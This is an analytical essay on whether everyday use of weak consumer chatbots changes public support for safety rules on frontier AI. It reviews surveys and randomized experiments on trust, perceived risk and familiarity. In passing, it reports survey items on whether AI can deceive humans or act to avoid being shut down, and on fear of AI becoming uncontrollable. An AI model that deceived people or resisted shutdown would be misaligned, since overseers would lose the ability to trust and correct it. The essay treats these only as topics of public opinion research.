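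The survey results do not break down support for the rules by amount of AI use, but they show that users trust AI more. Among users, 46% trusted it somewhat or fully to make fair and unbiased decisions, compared with 31% of all adults. That extra trust might lower support for the rules only slightly. Of the 80% of adults who wanted to keep the rules, 30% trusted AI, so 24% of all adults both trusted AI and wanted to keep the rules. This means that about 77% of those who trusted AI (24 out of 31) wanted to keep the rules, compared with about 81% of everyone else. If the whole public trusted AI as much as users do, and support within each group stayed the same, overall support would fall from 80% to 79%.

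This tests one way that using AI might affect people's opinions about regulation, which is through their trust in AI's fairness. A person can trust AI to be fair but think it is weak, or fear it because it works so well. Gallup also didn't ask which rules people had in mind, and many may have been thinking of rules about their personal data.

Greater AI use was associated with opposition to regulation on one measure, but that measure concerned a much stricter and stranger rule. *Subjective Experience in AI Systems* (2025) reports a survey about AI systems that have experiences of their own, as animals do. Members of the public who used generative AI more were more opposed to discouraging or banning such systems, and less inclined to think them more dangerous than other AI. The analysis controlled for age, gender, religiosity and politics. Banning AI that can feel is very different from requiring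 tests for powerful models, and people may oppose a ban for reasons unrelated to safety.

### Familiarity before ChatGPT

Researchers had noticed the link between familiarity and acceptance before chatbots were common. Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues surveyed 1,000 US adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 for *Adopting AI* (2023), asking about self-driving vehicles, autonomous surgery, cyber defence and weapons. For the 2020 sample, they built a familiarity index from 0 to 5. People gained points for using AI at home or at work, for recognising that algorithms chose films or music for them, and for correctly answering two questions about machine learning.

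Moving from low to high familiarity with AI was associated with 9% more support for autonomous vehicles, 10% more for surgery and 6% more for cyber defence. The familiarity index had no clear relationship with support for autonomous weapons. When Horowitz and colleagues tested the parts of the index separately, experience with AI accounted for most of the index's association with support and knowledge of AI for almost none, though they thought the knowledge questions may have been too hard.

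Later work distinguishes more clearly between using AI and knowing about it. *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (Li, Bickersteth and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of ChatGPT in which people who knew more about it saw greater risks, while people who had used it tended to see its benefits. *Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Lundgren and Tallberg, 2026) reports that in seven countries, people who know more about AI support regulating it more. Using a chatbot every day evidently doesn't supply that knowledge. In the Rutgers survey, 82% of daily users said they understood the basics of AI, but on a test of 12 statements they got 49% right, one percentage point more than the average adult.

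People can accept a technology and still want it regulated. Most people who are happy to fly expect someone to have inspected the aeroplane. The older surveys measured whether people would allow AI to do a job, and someone could say yes to robotic surgery assuming a regulator would approve the robot first. These surveys are therefore better evidence that hope and anxiety differ with AI use than they are for the smaller difference in views on regulation.

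### Who becomes a heavy user

All these comparisons carry a selection effect. In Horowitz and colleagues' sample, for example, 42% of people who had never used a ride-hailing app supported self-driving vehicles, compared with more than 60% of those who had. The researchers' explanation was that passengers who already let a stranger drive find it easier to let a machine do it. But people who like new technology may also be quicker to try both. A difference of almost 20% remained after controlling for demographics and familiarity with AI, which weakens that alternative explanation, though no survey controls for everything that makes someone an early adopter.

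With AI, selection could easily produce the whole gap. Russell and colleagues found that the groups with the most favourable views of AI also used it most. Men under 55 were the clearest case, with 63% viewing AI favourably, compared with 49% overall, and 23% using it several times a day, compared with 15% overall. In Pew's survey, more than half of non-users said worry about their personal information was a major reason they stayed away from chatbots. These people probably wanted privacy laws before chatbots existed, so they would raise support for regulation among non-users even if using AI changed no one's mind.

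Party strongly affects people's answers but explains little of the gap between heavy users and others, because Democrats and Republicans were about equally likely to be heavy users (33% and 34%) in Annenberg's summer survey. Age shows no consistent link between use and views on regulation. Adults aged 30 to 49 were the most likely to be heavy users (46%) and the least likely to say that the government had done too little (64%), but adults under 30 were the next heaviest users (37%) and the most in favor of regulation (74%). Annenberg's release describes a full set of controls for people's outlook on AI but not for their views on regulation, so some mixture of education, income and temperament may still explain the difference.

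Because so many people answered both surveys, researchers could compare the earlier and later answers of those who started using AI more between spring and summer. That would remove the effect of fixed differences between people, such as a lifelong dislike of government. The Annenberg Public Policy Center did something similar for data centres and found that people's use of AI in the spring did not predict opposition to data centres in the summer. However, some people may take up AI because their opinion of it has already improved, and only random assignment would solve that problem.

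### Frequency of use and quality of experience

A more serious problem is that the complacency hypothesis is about people who are unimpressed by AI, and frequency of use doesn't identify them. Someone can think little of AI and still use it constantly because their job requires it. In the Rutgers survey, 31% of employed adults said theirs did. An insurance clerk who has to use an assistant that garbles policy numbers and a programmer who relies on a similar system to complete a day's work would both count as heavy users in any of these polls.

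Light use doesn't mean disappointment either. A retired teacher may ask a chatbot only two questions a month because she has nothing else to ask, and be astonished by both answers. Someone who gave up on chatbots more than a month ago counts as a non-user, much as in Pew's survey. The people the hypothesis describes best could be in any of the three groups.

Heavy users may also have better products. Epoch AI's *Half of employed AI users now use it for work* found that, among employed users, 38% of those on free plans used AI at least as much for work as for personal tasks, compared with 58% of those who paid for their own subscription and 76% of those whose employer provided one. The survey doesn't show whether better access leads to more use or more use leads to better access. Either way, people who use AI most intensively at work are more likely to have a paid product, which usually means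 a stronger model.

If the same is true of Annenberg's heavy users, the group with slightly lower support for regulation would have seen the best AI, while the light users, who see more of the weak free products, would support regulation as much as people who use no AI at all. That would be nearly the opposite of what the complacency hypothesis predicts. It would suggest that useful products reassure people and that mediocre ones have very little effect.

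The polls can't confirm this reading either, because an average for all heavy users doesn't show how they differ from one another. Suppose half of heavy users are impressed by AI and half are not. If 70% of the impressed half and 56% of the unimpressed half want more regulation, the group's average is 63%, and complacency among the unimpressed is real. If the two figures are swapped, the average is still 63%, but being impressed lowers support. Annenberg's figure is equally consistent with both cases.

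The faults people notice when they use AI may also affect how much regulation they want. Li and colleagues gave 960 Americans scenarios about failures of a fictional chatbot. Participants were generally aware of faults in a chatbot's answers, such as invented facts, but often unaware of those that begin earlier, in how a developer collects data or decides to release a model. Frontier safety rules mostly concern that earlier stage. A heavy user might see many wrong answers and learn to check sources without ever having a reason to wonder who tested the model before its release.

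## Which beliefs go with support for strict rules

The two middle steps of the complacency hypothesis are that thinking AI is weak leads people to think it is harmless, and that thinking it is harmless leads them to see less need for rules. Good evidence supports the second step. There is much less evidence for the first, and some of the evidence suggests the opposite.

### Perceived risk and trust

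*Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds* (Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) compares people's beliefs with the policies they supported, using a survey of 1,099 US adults about advanced AI. The survey took place in mid-2023, a few months after GPT-4 came out. It measured support for two kinds of policy, each with three statements that people rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree).

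- **Slowing AI development:** support for public campaigns to slow it, support for government regulation that slows it, and opposition to such regulation (which counted in reverse).
- **Bans:** a ban on developing artificial general intelligence smarter than humans, a global ban on data centres large enough to train such systems, and a global ban on developing sentient AI.

The first two bans would bind only companies at or near the frontier, so this is evidence about frontier safety rules as well as general regulation.

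The researchers measured perceived risk by averaging how strongly people agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction and that it may harm them personally, other Americans and future generations. They also measured trust in AI companies (for example, whether the companies put safety over profits), trust in AI itself (chatbots, language models, robots and game-playing AI), and trust in government to regulate it. The table shows how support differed between people who were one standard deviation apart on one belief but alike in their other beliefs, demographics and exposure to AI. A standard deviation measures how widely answers spread around their average.

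| One standard deviation more | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Perceived risk | +0.49 | +0.59 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Trust in AI itself | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Trust in government | +0.16 | +0.12 |

People who scored 1.6 points higher on the survey's scale of perceived risk scored about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing AI and 1 point higher on support for bans. Demographics and exposure alone explained 6% to 8% of the variation in support. Adding trust raised this to between 20% and 28%, and adding perceived risk raised it to 46%.

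Trust in companies was more strongly associated with lower support before Bullock and colleagues accounted for perceived risk, at −0.27 for slowing AI and −0.11 for bans. Perceived risk may therefore explain much of this association, since people who trust a company to control its models have less reason to fear them.

The negative figures for trust in AI itself support the distrust hypothesis. Among people who saw equal risk, those who trusted AI less were more in favor of both slowdowns and bans, so distrust can go with support for frontier rules as well as rules about consumer products. But "trust" is broad, and a person may distrust robots without ever having seen one make a mistake.

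The figures for perceived risk are probably somewhat inflated. Believing that AI is likely to cause human extinction is close to the same opinion as wanting to ban AI smarter than humans. Agreement also counted as concern on every statement about risk or bans, so people who tend to agree with whatever they read would score high on both. The slowdown measure had one reversed statement, which may partly explain its lower figure. Because people answered everything in a single survey, the results can't show whether worry produces support for rules.

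Perceived risk also mattered in Lundgren and Tallberg's December 2025 survey of 14,239 people in seven countries. They asked only whether AI "requires regulation", without naming a type of rule or model. On a seven-point scale, people who saw AI as more of a risk than an opportunity scored 0.63 points higher, after controls, than those who saw it as more of an opportunity. Trust in technology firms made no clear difference. The two results are compatible, because trusting Google is easier to reconcile with thinking that AI requires some regulation than with wanting the government to slow the company down.

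### Does support depend on thinking AI powerful?

Bullock and colleagues didn't ask people what they thought AI could do. Interviewers for a June 2023 survey commissioned by the German federal government's press office came closer, by asking whether AI would produce work indistinguishable from a human's. In *Understanding support for AI regulation*, Cremaschi, Lee and Leonelli (2025) built a statistical model of the answers from 1,506 telephone interviews. Believing that AI could match human work explained practically none of the variation in support for legal requirements, but there was little variation to explain because 90% wanted them.

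The same belief had an odd relationship with fear of losing control of AI.

| AI's work will be indistinguishable from a human's | Strongly fear AI will become uncontrollable |
| --- | --- |
| Strongly disagree | 44% |
| Somewhat disagree | 26% |
| Somewhat agree | 26% |
| Strongly agree | 50% |

The people most certain that AI would fall short of humans were almost as frightened as the people most certain that it wouldn't. This goes against the complacency hypothesis, which predicts that the first row would have the lowest figure. Some of this result may come from respondents who give strong answers to every question. But someone can also coherently think that AI works badly and that companies will put it in charge of things anyway.

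Of those who strongly feared that AI could become uncontrollable, 48% thought the European Union's planned AI rules were not strict enough, compared with 17% of those who strongly rejected that idea.

Indifference may lower support more than a low opinion of AI does. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, support for regulation was lowest among people who chose the midpoint between "opportunity" and "risk", who scored 0.21 points lower than the optimists. Someone who thinks of AI as a toy might well choose the midpoint, which would fit the complacency hypothesis. But so might someone who sees both enormous risks and enormous opportunities, or someone who isn't reading the questions. About four in ten respondents failed a rather demanding attention check.

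The closest thing to a direct test is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 US adults for the Future of Life Institute, the advocacy group behind the 2023 call for a six-month pause. The pollster asked people when, if ever, AI would have each of 16 abilities. Most respondents knew that AI could already translate correctly. Just under half knew it could deceive humans, and fewer knew it could act to avoid being shut down. The 24% of people who got at least 12 answers right saw much more danger in superhuman AI than the 15% who got seven or fewer.

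| Good reason not to develop superhuman AI | High scorers | Low scorers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Potential extinction of humanity | 79% | 48% |
| AI becoming impossible to control | 77% | 52% |
| Concentration of power in its creators | 75% | 48% |

Low scorers were also less impressed by the benefits, so part of the difference may be that they had weaker opinions about everything. But the gaps on benefits were smaller. For example, 69% of high scorers and 59% of low scorers thought solving major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI.

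This is the best support for the idea that underestimating AI makes people calmer about it. However, the score measures accuracy, not how highly people rate AI. Someone who believed that AI could already run a successful company would lose a point for overestimating it. High scorers were also older and more likely to have gone to college, and Bryson Gillette compared the groups without adjusting for age or education.

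Low scorers' policy views were hard to reconcile. Their second most popular approach was an immediate pause until AI is proven safe, yet 39% of them supported unrestricted development, a larger share than in most other groups. Many of them probably had no settled view that experience with a chatbot could change.

### Multiplying the links

Even if every step in the chain is real, the total effect could be very small. In the calculation below, the figure of 0.49 applies only to the last step, and the figures for the other two are assumptions for illustration. The calculation also treats all three as causal effects, although Bullock and colleagues found only an association.

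1. One standard deviation more contact with weak AI products lowers perceived capability by 0.2 standard deviations (assumed).
2. One standard deviation less perceived capability lowers perceived risk by 0.3 (assumed).
3. One standard deviation less perceived risk lowers support for slowing AI by 0.49.

0.2 × 0.3 × 0.49 ≈ 0.03

A drop of 0.03 standard deviations is about a twentieth of a point on the seven-point scale. If 65% of people supported a slowdown before the drop, about 64% would support it afterwards, assuming attitudes follow a bell curve. To have an 80% chance of detecting a relationship this weak, a pollster would need around 9,000 respondents, roughly eight times as many as Bullock and colleagues had.

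The effect would be larger if the assumed steps were stronger. At 0.5 each, their product would be 0.12. It would also be larger if weak products lowered support without changing perceived risk, such as by making AI seem too dull to need laws. Random error in survey answers also tends to make relationships look weaker than they are. A capability demonstration skips the first step. If one raised perceived capability by a full standard deviation, support would rise by 0.15 under the original assumptions, five times the drop from weak products.

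If the distrust hypothesis is right, distrust could cancel the effect of complacency. Suppose that the same contact with weak products also lowers trust in AI itself by 0.2 standard deviations. Based on the figure of −0.18 in the first table, that drop in trust would raise support for slowing AI by 0.036, slightly more than complacency lowers it.

### Knowing about AI and feeling good at it

If chatbots taught people about AI, they might increase support for regulation. In Lundgren and Tallberg's survey, people with high knowledge scored 0.26 points higher on support than everyone else, after controls. The 23% of respondents with "high knowledge" correctly answered three questions: which of several things was an application of AI (face recognition), which company worked on AI (Anthropic) and which feared consequence came from AI (deepfakes). Someone could answer all three without knowing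 what the best models can do, so the result is weak evidence of how perceived capability relates to support.

The same respondents also compared pairs of proposed rules, some aimed at people's safety and some at innovation. Knowledge was associated with wanting regulation, but respondents with high knowledge preferred the safety rules by about as much as everyone else did.

By contrast, confidence in one's own use of AI seems to go with less support for strict rules. Chung, Kim and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,004 Americans for *I see a double-edged sword* and found that people tended to think they used ChatGPT more critically, ethically and efficiently than others did. The wider people thought this gap was, the less they supported government regulation of ChatGPT and the more they supported programmes to teach people to use it well. The gap was influenced by how much people thought they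 knew about ChatGPT, but not by their actual knowledge.

Bryson Gillette found a similar split. People who scored high on the abilities test tended to support strict rules, but 46% of people who claimed advanced or expert knowledge supported unrestricted development.

This suggests that weak products could lower support for rules without making anyone think that AI is harmless. Someone who has spent a year catching a chatbot's mistakes may conclude that he can control it and that other people need training. That view is reasonable for a chatbot that invents book titles, but not for a model that can break into a company's network, because a user's skill at checking answers doesn't protect anyone from such an attack. However, Chung and colleagues' survey can't show that using ChatGPT produces this confidence, and people who dislike regulation may just be more self-assured.

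Knowing little about AI can also make people keener to use it. Tully, Longoni and Appel (2025), in *Lower Artificial Intelligence Literacy Predicts Greater AI Receptivity*, found this in cross-country data and six further studies. People who knew less were keener because they were more likely to see AI as magical, not because they thought it more capable, more ethical or less of a threat to humanity. If silly mistakes make AI seem less magical, people might lose interest in using it without becoming less worried about its dangers. But Tully and colleagues studied willingness to use AI, not opinions about rules.

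### How the question changes the answer

Polls that ask specifically about powerful AI find large majorities for strict rules, though the size of the majority depends heavily on the wording. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026), from the AI Policy Institute, which favours binding rules for advanced AI, reports a June 2026 survey of 1,007 likely US voters from opt-in online panels. In that survey, 86% agreed that the most powerful AI systems should have a guaranteed off switch, and 6% disagreed.

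The statement was easy to agree with because it didn't mention who would hold the switch, how it would work or what it would cost. Support was lower when the AI Policy Institute asked about particular policies or made people choose between two.

| Question | For the stricter option | Against, or for the alternative |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Guaranteed off switch (agree or disagree) | 86% | 6% |
| No smarter-than-human AI until companies can show control (agree or disagree) | 82% | 8% |
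| Mandatory safety testing before release (support or oppose) | 71% | 13% |
| Required or voluntary government review | 65% | 22% |
| National-security testing (support or oppose) | 59% | 23% |
| Temporary ban on more powerful AI, or mandatory standards | 21% | 66% |

The second and last rows describe fairly similar policies, which would both stop companies from building much stronger AI until someone shows that it is safe. But 82% agreed with the second and 21% chose the last, because the last question also offered mandatory standards as an option. When the only alternative to the ban was no regulation, 63% chose the ban. It seems that most voters want some regulation and would accept a ban if they were offered nothing milder.

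In the Future of Life Institute's survey, nearly three-quarters of respondents supported slow, heavily regulated development of advanced AI, and just under two-thirds supported an immediate pause until it is proven safe. Before giving their opinions, they read descriptions of expert-level and superhuman AI. The second description mentioned enormous benefits, but also critics' warnings of "extreme risks" and many researchers' view that superhuman AI could follow expert-level AI within months or even weeks. Because respondents had just read about AI far stronger than any chatbot they had used, the survey is a poor measure of what everyday experience leads people to want.

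Neither sponsor's views make the answers false, and the AI Policy Institute deserves some credit for testing its preferred policies against alternatives. It found 71% support for mandatory testing, close to the 68% of adults who told Annenberg that the government had done too little to regulate AI. The polls differ too much for an exact comparison, but they show no sign that support falls sharply when a question names powerful models.

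### Whether complaints lead to frontier rules

People who are fed up with chatbot errors, data collection or fake videos may want laws about those problems without wanting rules that would restrain frontier models. Li and colleagues asked 960 Americans, nearly all of them users of generative AI, to each respond to one of 24 scenarios. Half saw only an ordinary task, such as asking a chatbot for a recipe safe for a friend with a nut allergy, and had to imagine what could go wrong. This group's most common answers were poor-quality output (28%) and invented facts (27%). They rarely mentioned malicious use or problems with how developers collect data.

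When asked who should deal with AI's potential harms, 49% of participants named government or regulators and 47% named AI companies. Participants often expected users to check for false answers, but they wanted government and companies to provide guardrails, reduce water and energy use, treat data better, protect people from scams and help those who lose their jobs. Few mentioned auditors or oversight boards, which many frontier safety proposals depend on.

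People complain most often that weak AI products get things wrong, but this may be the complaint least likely to lead them to demand rules for frontier models. A lawyer who gets an invented precedent from a chatbot might want a clearer warning or a refund. Neither would require the developer to find out whether its next model can help someone make a biological weapon.

Worries about privacy and deepfakes lead to laws more readily, but those laws would also do little to make powerful models safer. A strict privacy law would bind frontier developers, since they train on enormous amounts of personal data, but a developer could comply fully and still build a dangerous model. A law against deepfakes would mainly affect image and video generators and the people who misuse them, and would not affect a powerful coding model that a company uses only internally.

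However, these worries tend to occur in the same people. In the German survey, 56% of those who strongly agreed that AI would spread more misinformation also strongly feared that it would become uncontrollable, compared with 19% of those who strongly disagreed. A voter who is angry about fake videos may therefore be easy to persuade that powerful models need testing, even if she wouldn't have thought of it herself. Whether she supports a testing law or only a deepfake law would then depend largely on which one politicians offer.

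## Experiments that let people use AI

Surveys that compare users with non-users can't separate the effect of using AI from differences in who chooses to use it. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport?* (2026) acknowledges this limitation in its finding that users are more optimistic.

Danish researchers asked 5,899 people about AI in healthcare in 2022 and again in 2024. According to *ChatGPT use reduces uncertainty on healthcare AI*, people who were undecided in 2022 were more likely to see benefits by 2024 if they had tried ChatGPT in between, even though attitudes overall moved slightly towards caution. But some of them may have been growing more positive about AI before they tried it, so surveying the same people twice doesn't fully show whether using AI changed their views.

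Random assignment solves this problem because participants don't choose whether to use AI. If a coin toss decides who uses a chatbot, both groups will have roughly the same mix of enthusiasts and sceptics. Any later difference in opinion must come from what the groups did or from chance, and researchers can calculate how large a difference chance is likely to produce.

### Three office tasks with ChatGPT

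*Rage Against the Machine?* (Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia, 2024) describes a July 2023 experiment that bears more directly on the complacency hypothesis than any other. The polling company YouGov recruited 1,041 working-age UK adults with ChatGPT accounts, though 23% of them said they never used it. The researchers encouraged 504 participants, chosen at random, to use ChatGPT for three tasks and told the other 537, the control group, to do the same tasks without it.

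1. Improve a harsh, badly spelled email about a workplace dispute.
2. Judge how persuasive two texts were, one for and one against a universal basic income.
3. Answer three questions about a difficult passage, adapted from a law-school admission test.

The median participant finished the whole survey in about 28 minutes. After the tasks, everyone answered the same questions about their job, AI and what the government should do.

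| Agreed, or thought it likely | Control group | ChatGPT group |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People like me will benefit from AI | 62% | 71% |
| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 49% | 56% |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 67% | 58% |
| AI is a serious threat to humanity | 49% | 39% |
| AI, software or a robot will replace me at work | 19% | 16% |
| I will lose my job for lack of technological skill | 9% | 9% |

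The differences in the first four rows are statistically significant, but the two about jobs are not. Support for limits was 8.3 points lower in the ChatGPT group, with a margin of error of about six points, so the true effect could be anywhere from two to 14 points.

Before collecting any data, the researchers publicly registered the opposite prediction, that people who used ChatGPT would worry more about their jobs and think worse of AI. They are therefore unlikely to have steered the experiment towards the result they found, but it also means they came up with their explanation after seeing the data.

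Haslberger and colleagues correctly predicted that ChatGPT users would want more help for workers. On a five-point scale, the ChatGPT group scored 0.21 points higher in support for government-provided training for everyone who wants it. It also scored 0.14 higher on guaranteeing jobs and 0.13 higher on supporting the unemployed, but these two differences were only marginally significant. The researchers suggest that participants expected to gain from AI themselves but thought that others might lose. In the abstract of the published version (2025), they claim only that using AI strengthens support for "activating" social policy, meaning measures such as retraining that help people into work. The University of St.Gallen's *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (2025) says that participants who used ChatGPT were also less likely to want the government to restrict AI.

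Using ChatGPT therefore seems to have made people less supportive of government restraints on the technology and more supportive of government help in coping with it. A poll with only a general question about whether the government should "do more about AI" could miss both changes, because they would partly cancel out.

### A weak model that worked well

This seems to fit the complacency hypothesis, since people saw less danger in AI and wanted fewer limits on it after using a chatbot. Most of them probably used weak consumer AI, because about 84% of the account holders from whom YouGov drew the sample had free accounts. At the time, free accounts ran on GPT-3.5, while paying subscribers could use GPT-4.

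But the vast majority of participants who used ChatGPT rated it useful or very useful. An earlier paper on the same experiment, *No Great Equalizer* by Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia (2023), reports that it did improve their performance, by 0.41 to 0.92 standard deviations, and saved them time. If scores follow a bell curve, the smaller gain would lift an average participant above about 66% of the control group, and the larger one above about 82%. The complacency hypothesis is that people worry less about AI because it seems weak, but these participants had just seen it do their work well.

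Participants' comments complicate this a little. At the end, Haslberger and colleagues asked participants to describe in their own words what mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on the labour market. They used software to sort 1,003 answers into three themes, leaving out 38 that ChatGPT had probably written. The ChatGPT group wrote slightly more about the limitations of current AI and slightly less about job losses, but the differences were only about 1.4 percentage points, and the groups did not differ on safety and ethics. Still, the results suggest how a good product could make people complacent. Someone who finds ChatGPT excellent at fixing a rude email may come to see it as an email tool and find it harder to imagine it threatening humanity.

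Part of the fall in support for limits on AI probably had nothing to do with worry about humanity's survival. People who have just found a tool helpful may not want the government to take it away. A rough calculation supports this. Suppose that 80% of the people in the control group who saw AI as a threat to humanity wanted limits on it. About 54% of the others must then have wanted limits too, to give the overall figure of 67%. With that 26-point difference between the two groups, a 10.2-point drop in the share who saw a threat would lower support by 0.102 × 26, or 2.7 points. Even if everyone who saw a threat wanted limits, support would fall by only 6.7 points, and the measured fall was 8.3. Sampling error could explain that gap, and some people may have become less worried without changing their answer from "agree".

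There are several reasons to be cautious about this experiment's results. The question about limits didn't say which forms of AI the government should limit, so a participant could have been thinking of facial recognition. The control group may not have been neutral, since being told to avoid ChatGPT might make people suspicious of it or resentful about missing out. In a pre-test, the researchers tried a control group that heard nothing about AI, but they dropped it because its members gave worse answers and many of them used ChatGPT anyway.

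It's also unclear how long the effect lasted, because participants gave their opinions straight after the tasks. If each session with a chatbot permanently reduced support for limits by eight points, daily users would support almost no limits. In Annenberg's surveys, heavy users were only seven or eight points less likely than non-users to say that the government had done too little. The questions and countries differ, but the comparison suggests that the effect either fades or comes mostly from the first few good experiences.

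### More comfortable with AI, but no less keen on regulation

A later American experiment found that using AI improved people's attitudes to it but didn't change their views on regulation. In *The Impact of Generative AI on Social Media*, Møller, Romero and colleagues (2025) put 680 people into online discussion groups of five. Each group had three ten-minute conversations, about cats and dogs, the health benefits of oats, and universal basic income. Some groups had no AI, while others had one of four tools built on OpenAI's GPT-4o: a chat assistant, ready-made replies, feedback on drafts, or ideas for starting a conversation.

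The researchers asked participants for their opinions about AI before and after the experiment. Compared with the control group, people with the chat assistant became more comfortable with AI on social media, by 0.41 points on a five-point scale, and more inclined to think AI-generated content is accurate, by 0.26 points. Their agreement that AI "should be regulated to prevent misuse and ensure ethical use" barely changed (−0.003 points).

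The American result contradicts the British one less strongly than it seems to. The 95% interval around its estimate runs from −0.24 to +0.24. The UK's 8.3-point drop is about 0.18 standard deviations, or roughly 0.18 points on a five-point scale with a typical spread of answers, and the American experiment could easily have missed an effect of that size. The statement in the American experiment was also easier to agree with than one about government limits, since few people favour misuse.

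Participants in the groups with the chat assistant or the conversation starters rated other people's comments as less informative and lower in quality than the control group did. Many also complained that the AI's text was generic or robotic. This experience should have raised their support for regulating AI if poor output makes people distrust it, or lowered their support if poor output makes AI seem too weak to need regulating. Support changed by no more than 0.02 points in either group. However, half an hour of dull comments about oats is a weak test of either hypothesis, and a bad answer about a child's medicine might have a much stronger effect.

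*First interactions with generative chatbots shape local but not global sentiments about AI* (Schmidt, Bersch and colleagues, 2025) describes another experiment, run in April 2023, when many people had never used a chatbot. Some of the 220 participants had a short conversation with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5. The experiment found no change in how they felt about AI as a whole. But with 110 people in each group, it had an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if the difference was at least about 0.38 standard deviations. The drop in perceived threat among British participants was about half that.

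Longer experiments have mostly studied people's social and emotional lives. In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use*, Guingrich and Graziano (2025) randomly assigned 183 people to spend ten minutes a day for three weeks either chatting with Replika, a companion chatbot, or playing word games. They found no significant overall effect on loneliness or relationships. Participants also answered questions about their perceptions of AI, but the researchers' hypotheses concerned social health and whether people saw the chatbot as humanlike. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (2025) examined emotional dependence on chatbots and time spent with other people. Three weeks of daily use is much closer to ordinary life than three office tasks, so it would be valuable to repeat this design with a few added questions about AI rules.

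### What people do after seeing an algorithm fail

None of these experiments set out to show people AI making mistakes, but psychologists have studied how people react to such mistakes since well before ChatGPT. In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey asked people to bet on either a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, which were sometimes their own. One task was to forecast how well business students would do on their course. Some participants first saw a series of the model's forecasts and how each turned out. The model did better than the humans but was often wrong, and people who had seen its results were less likely to bet on it, even when they had also seen the human do worse. They lost confidence in the model more quickly than in a person who made the same mistake.

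Later work found limits to this aversion. In 2018, the same researchers reported that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Chatbot users can rewrite anything they get, which may be why so many keep using products they know to be unreliable. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm rather than a person. So people don't seem to distrust algorithms from the start, and their aversion seems to depend partly on seeing errors.

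These findings don't support the complacency hypothesis, because participants decided whether to rely on an algorithm, and people can refuse to rely on something without thinking it harmless. A passenger who gives up on self-driving taxis after one runs a red light does so because they seem dangerous. If anything, the 2015 result fits the distrust hypothesis better. But it doesn't show that distrust leads to support for rules, since someone who can stop using a bad forecasting model may see no need for a law against it.

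One experiment tested whether a bad experience with an algorithm changes people's opinions about policy. In early 2023, researchers offered online workers in the US two tasks, one paying $3 and the other $1. They told some workers that an algorithm had decided who was suitable for the better-paid task, and others that a member of staff had, though the choice was actually random. Workers who believed an algorithm had decided were less satisfied and put in less effort. But King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* reports that their views on using AI in areas such as policing and welfare did not change, whether the algorithm had favoured or rejected them. Reading experts' comments about AI did change those views.

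About 1,500 workers completed that study, so its null result is more informative than one from 220 people. It suggests that many people don't connect their own experience with an algorithm to their views on what the government should do about AI. This is a problem for both hypotheses, which assume that people generalize from personal experience to political opinions. However, the workers were judging whether governments should use algorithms, not whether governments should regulate the companies that make them.

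### No test of weak models against strong ones

The most direct test of the complacency hypothesis would be to randomly assign people a weaker or stronger AI model and then measure their support for frontier safety rules. No published experiment appears to have done this. *Conversational AI increases political knowledge as effectively as self-directed internet search* (2025) used a similar design, randomly assigning people to Claude, GPT-4, Mistral or a web search. But it studied how well people learn political facts, and its main outcome was belief in misinformation.

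Haslberger's *How Do People Reason about Social Protection in the Age of AI?* describes a planned follow-up to the British experiment, with 3,000 people in the US and 3,000 in Germany. Some of its videos simulate a positive or negative experience of working with AI as a colleague or competitor, and others present experts' forecasts. The study will again measure views on social policy, and watching a simulation of working with AI is a weaker experience than using AI.

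In a proper test, researchers would give one group a small free model and another the best model available, have both groups use it for several weeks on their own tasks, and then ask whether they support testing, audits and pauses. To have an 80% chance of detecting a four-point difference in support, about half the effect in the UK, they would need roughly 2,200 people in each group.

They would also have to measure more than support for the rules. If the group with the weak model supported the rules less, that would be the best evidence so far for the complacency hypothesis. If that group supported them more, the weak model's mistakes could have made people distrust AI, or the strong model's usefulness could have reassured the other group, as ChatGPT seems to have reassured people in 2023. A third group that used no AI would help to separate these two explanations. Compared with that group,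 users of the weak model would want stricter rules if the cause was distrust, and users of the strong model would want looser rules if it was reassurance.

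## Experiments that tell or show people what AI can do

People can also learn what AI can do without using it, from a forecast, a speech or a news report. If people support rules less because they underestimate AI, information that makes AI seem more powerful should raise their support. Most experiments testing this have used predictions about jobs, so their results are more relevant to general AI regulation than to frontier safety rules.

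### Forecasts of job loss

According to UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug?* (2025), the political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to a control group or to read a forecast that "transformative AI" would cause job losses in 2026, 2030 or 2060. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) dates the survey to March 2024, so the earliest forecast was less than three years away. In each forecast, experts predicted that machine learning and robotics could replace workers in many professions, including software engineers, legal clerks, teachers and nurses.

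Participants then estimated when AI would automate their own job and other people's, and said how worried they were about losing work. They also gave their views on universal basic income, funding for retraining and limits on automation.

Together, the three forecasts made people more concerned about technological unemployment but did not change their policy preferences. Shorter timelines did not have a larger effect than longer ones. Only the 2060 forecast significantly raised worry on its own, perhaps because people found it more believable than a prediction of imminent upheaval. This result deserves little weight, because two forecasts can have almost the same effect even when only one is statistically significant.

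The experiment was large enough to detect a moderate change in support. If the four groups were equal in size, comparing everyone who read a forecast with the control group had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. That is about 6.5 percentage points on a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly. The experiment would probably have detected a change as big as the eight-point drop that Haslberger and colleagues measured after people used ChatGPT.

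The result is harder to apply to the complacency hypothesis, because the forecasts hardly changed what people expected from AI. UC Merced quotes the researchers as calling Americans' beliefs about automation "stubborn". If someone doesn't believe a forecast that AI will replace nurses by 2026, their unchanged view of policy doesn't show what they would want if they believed it.

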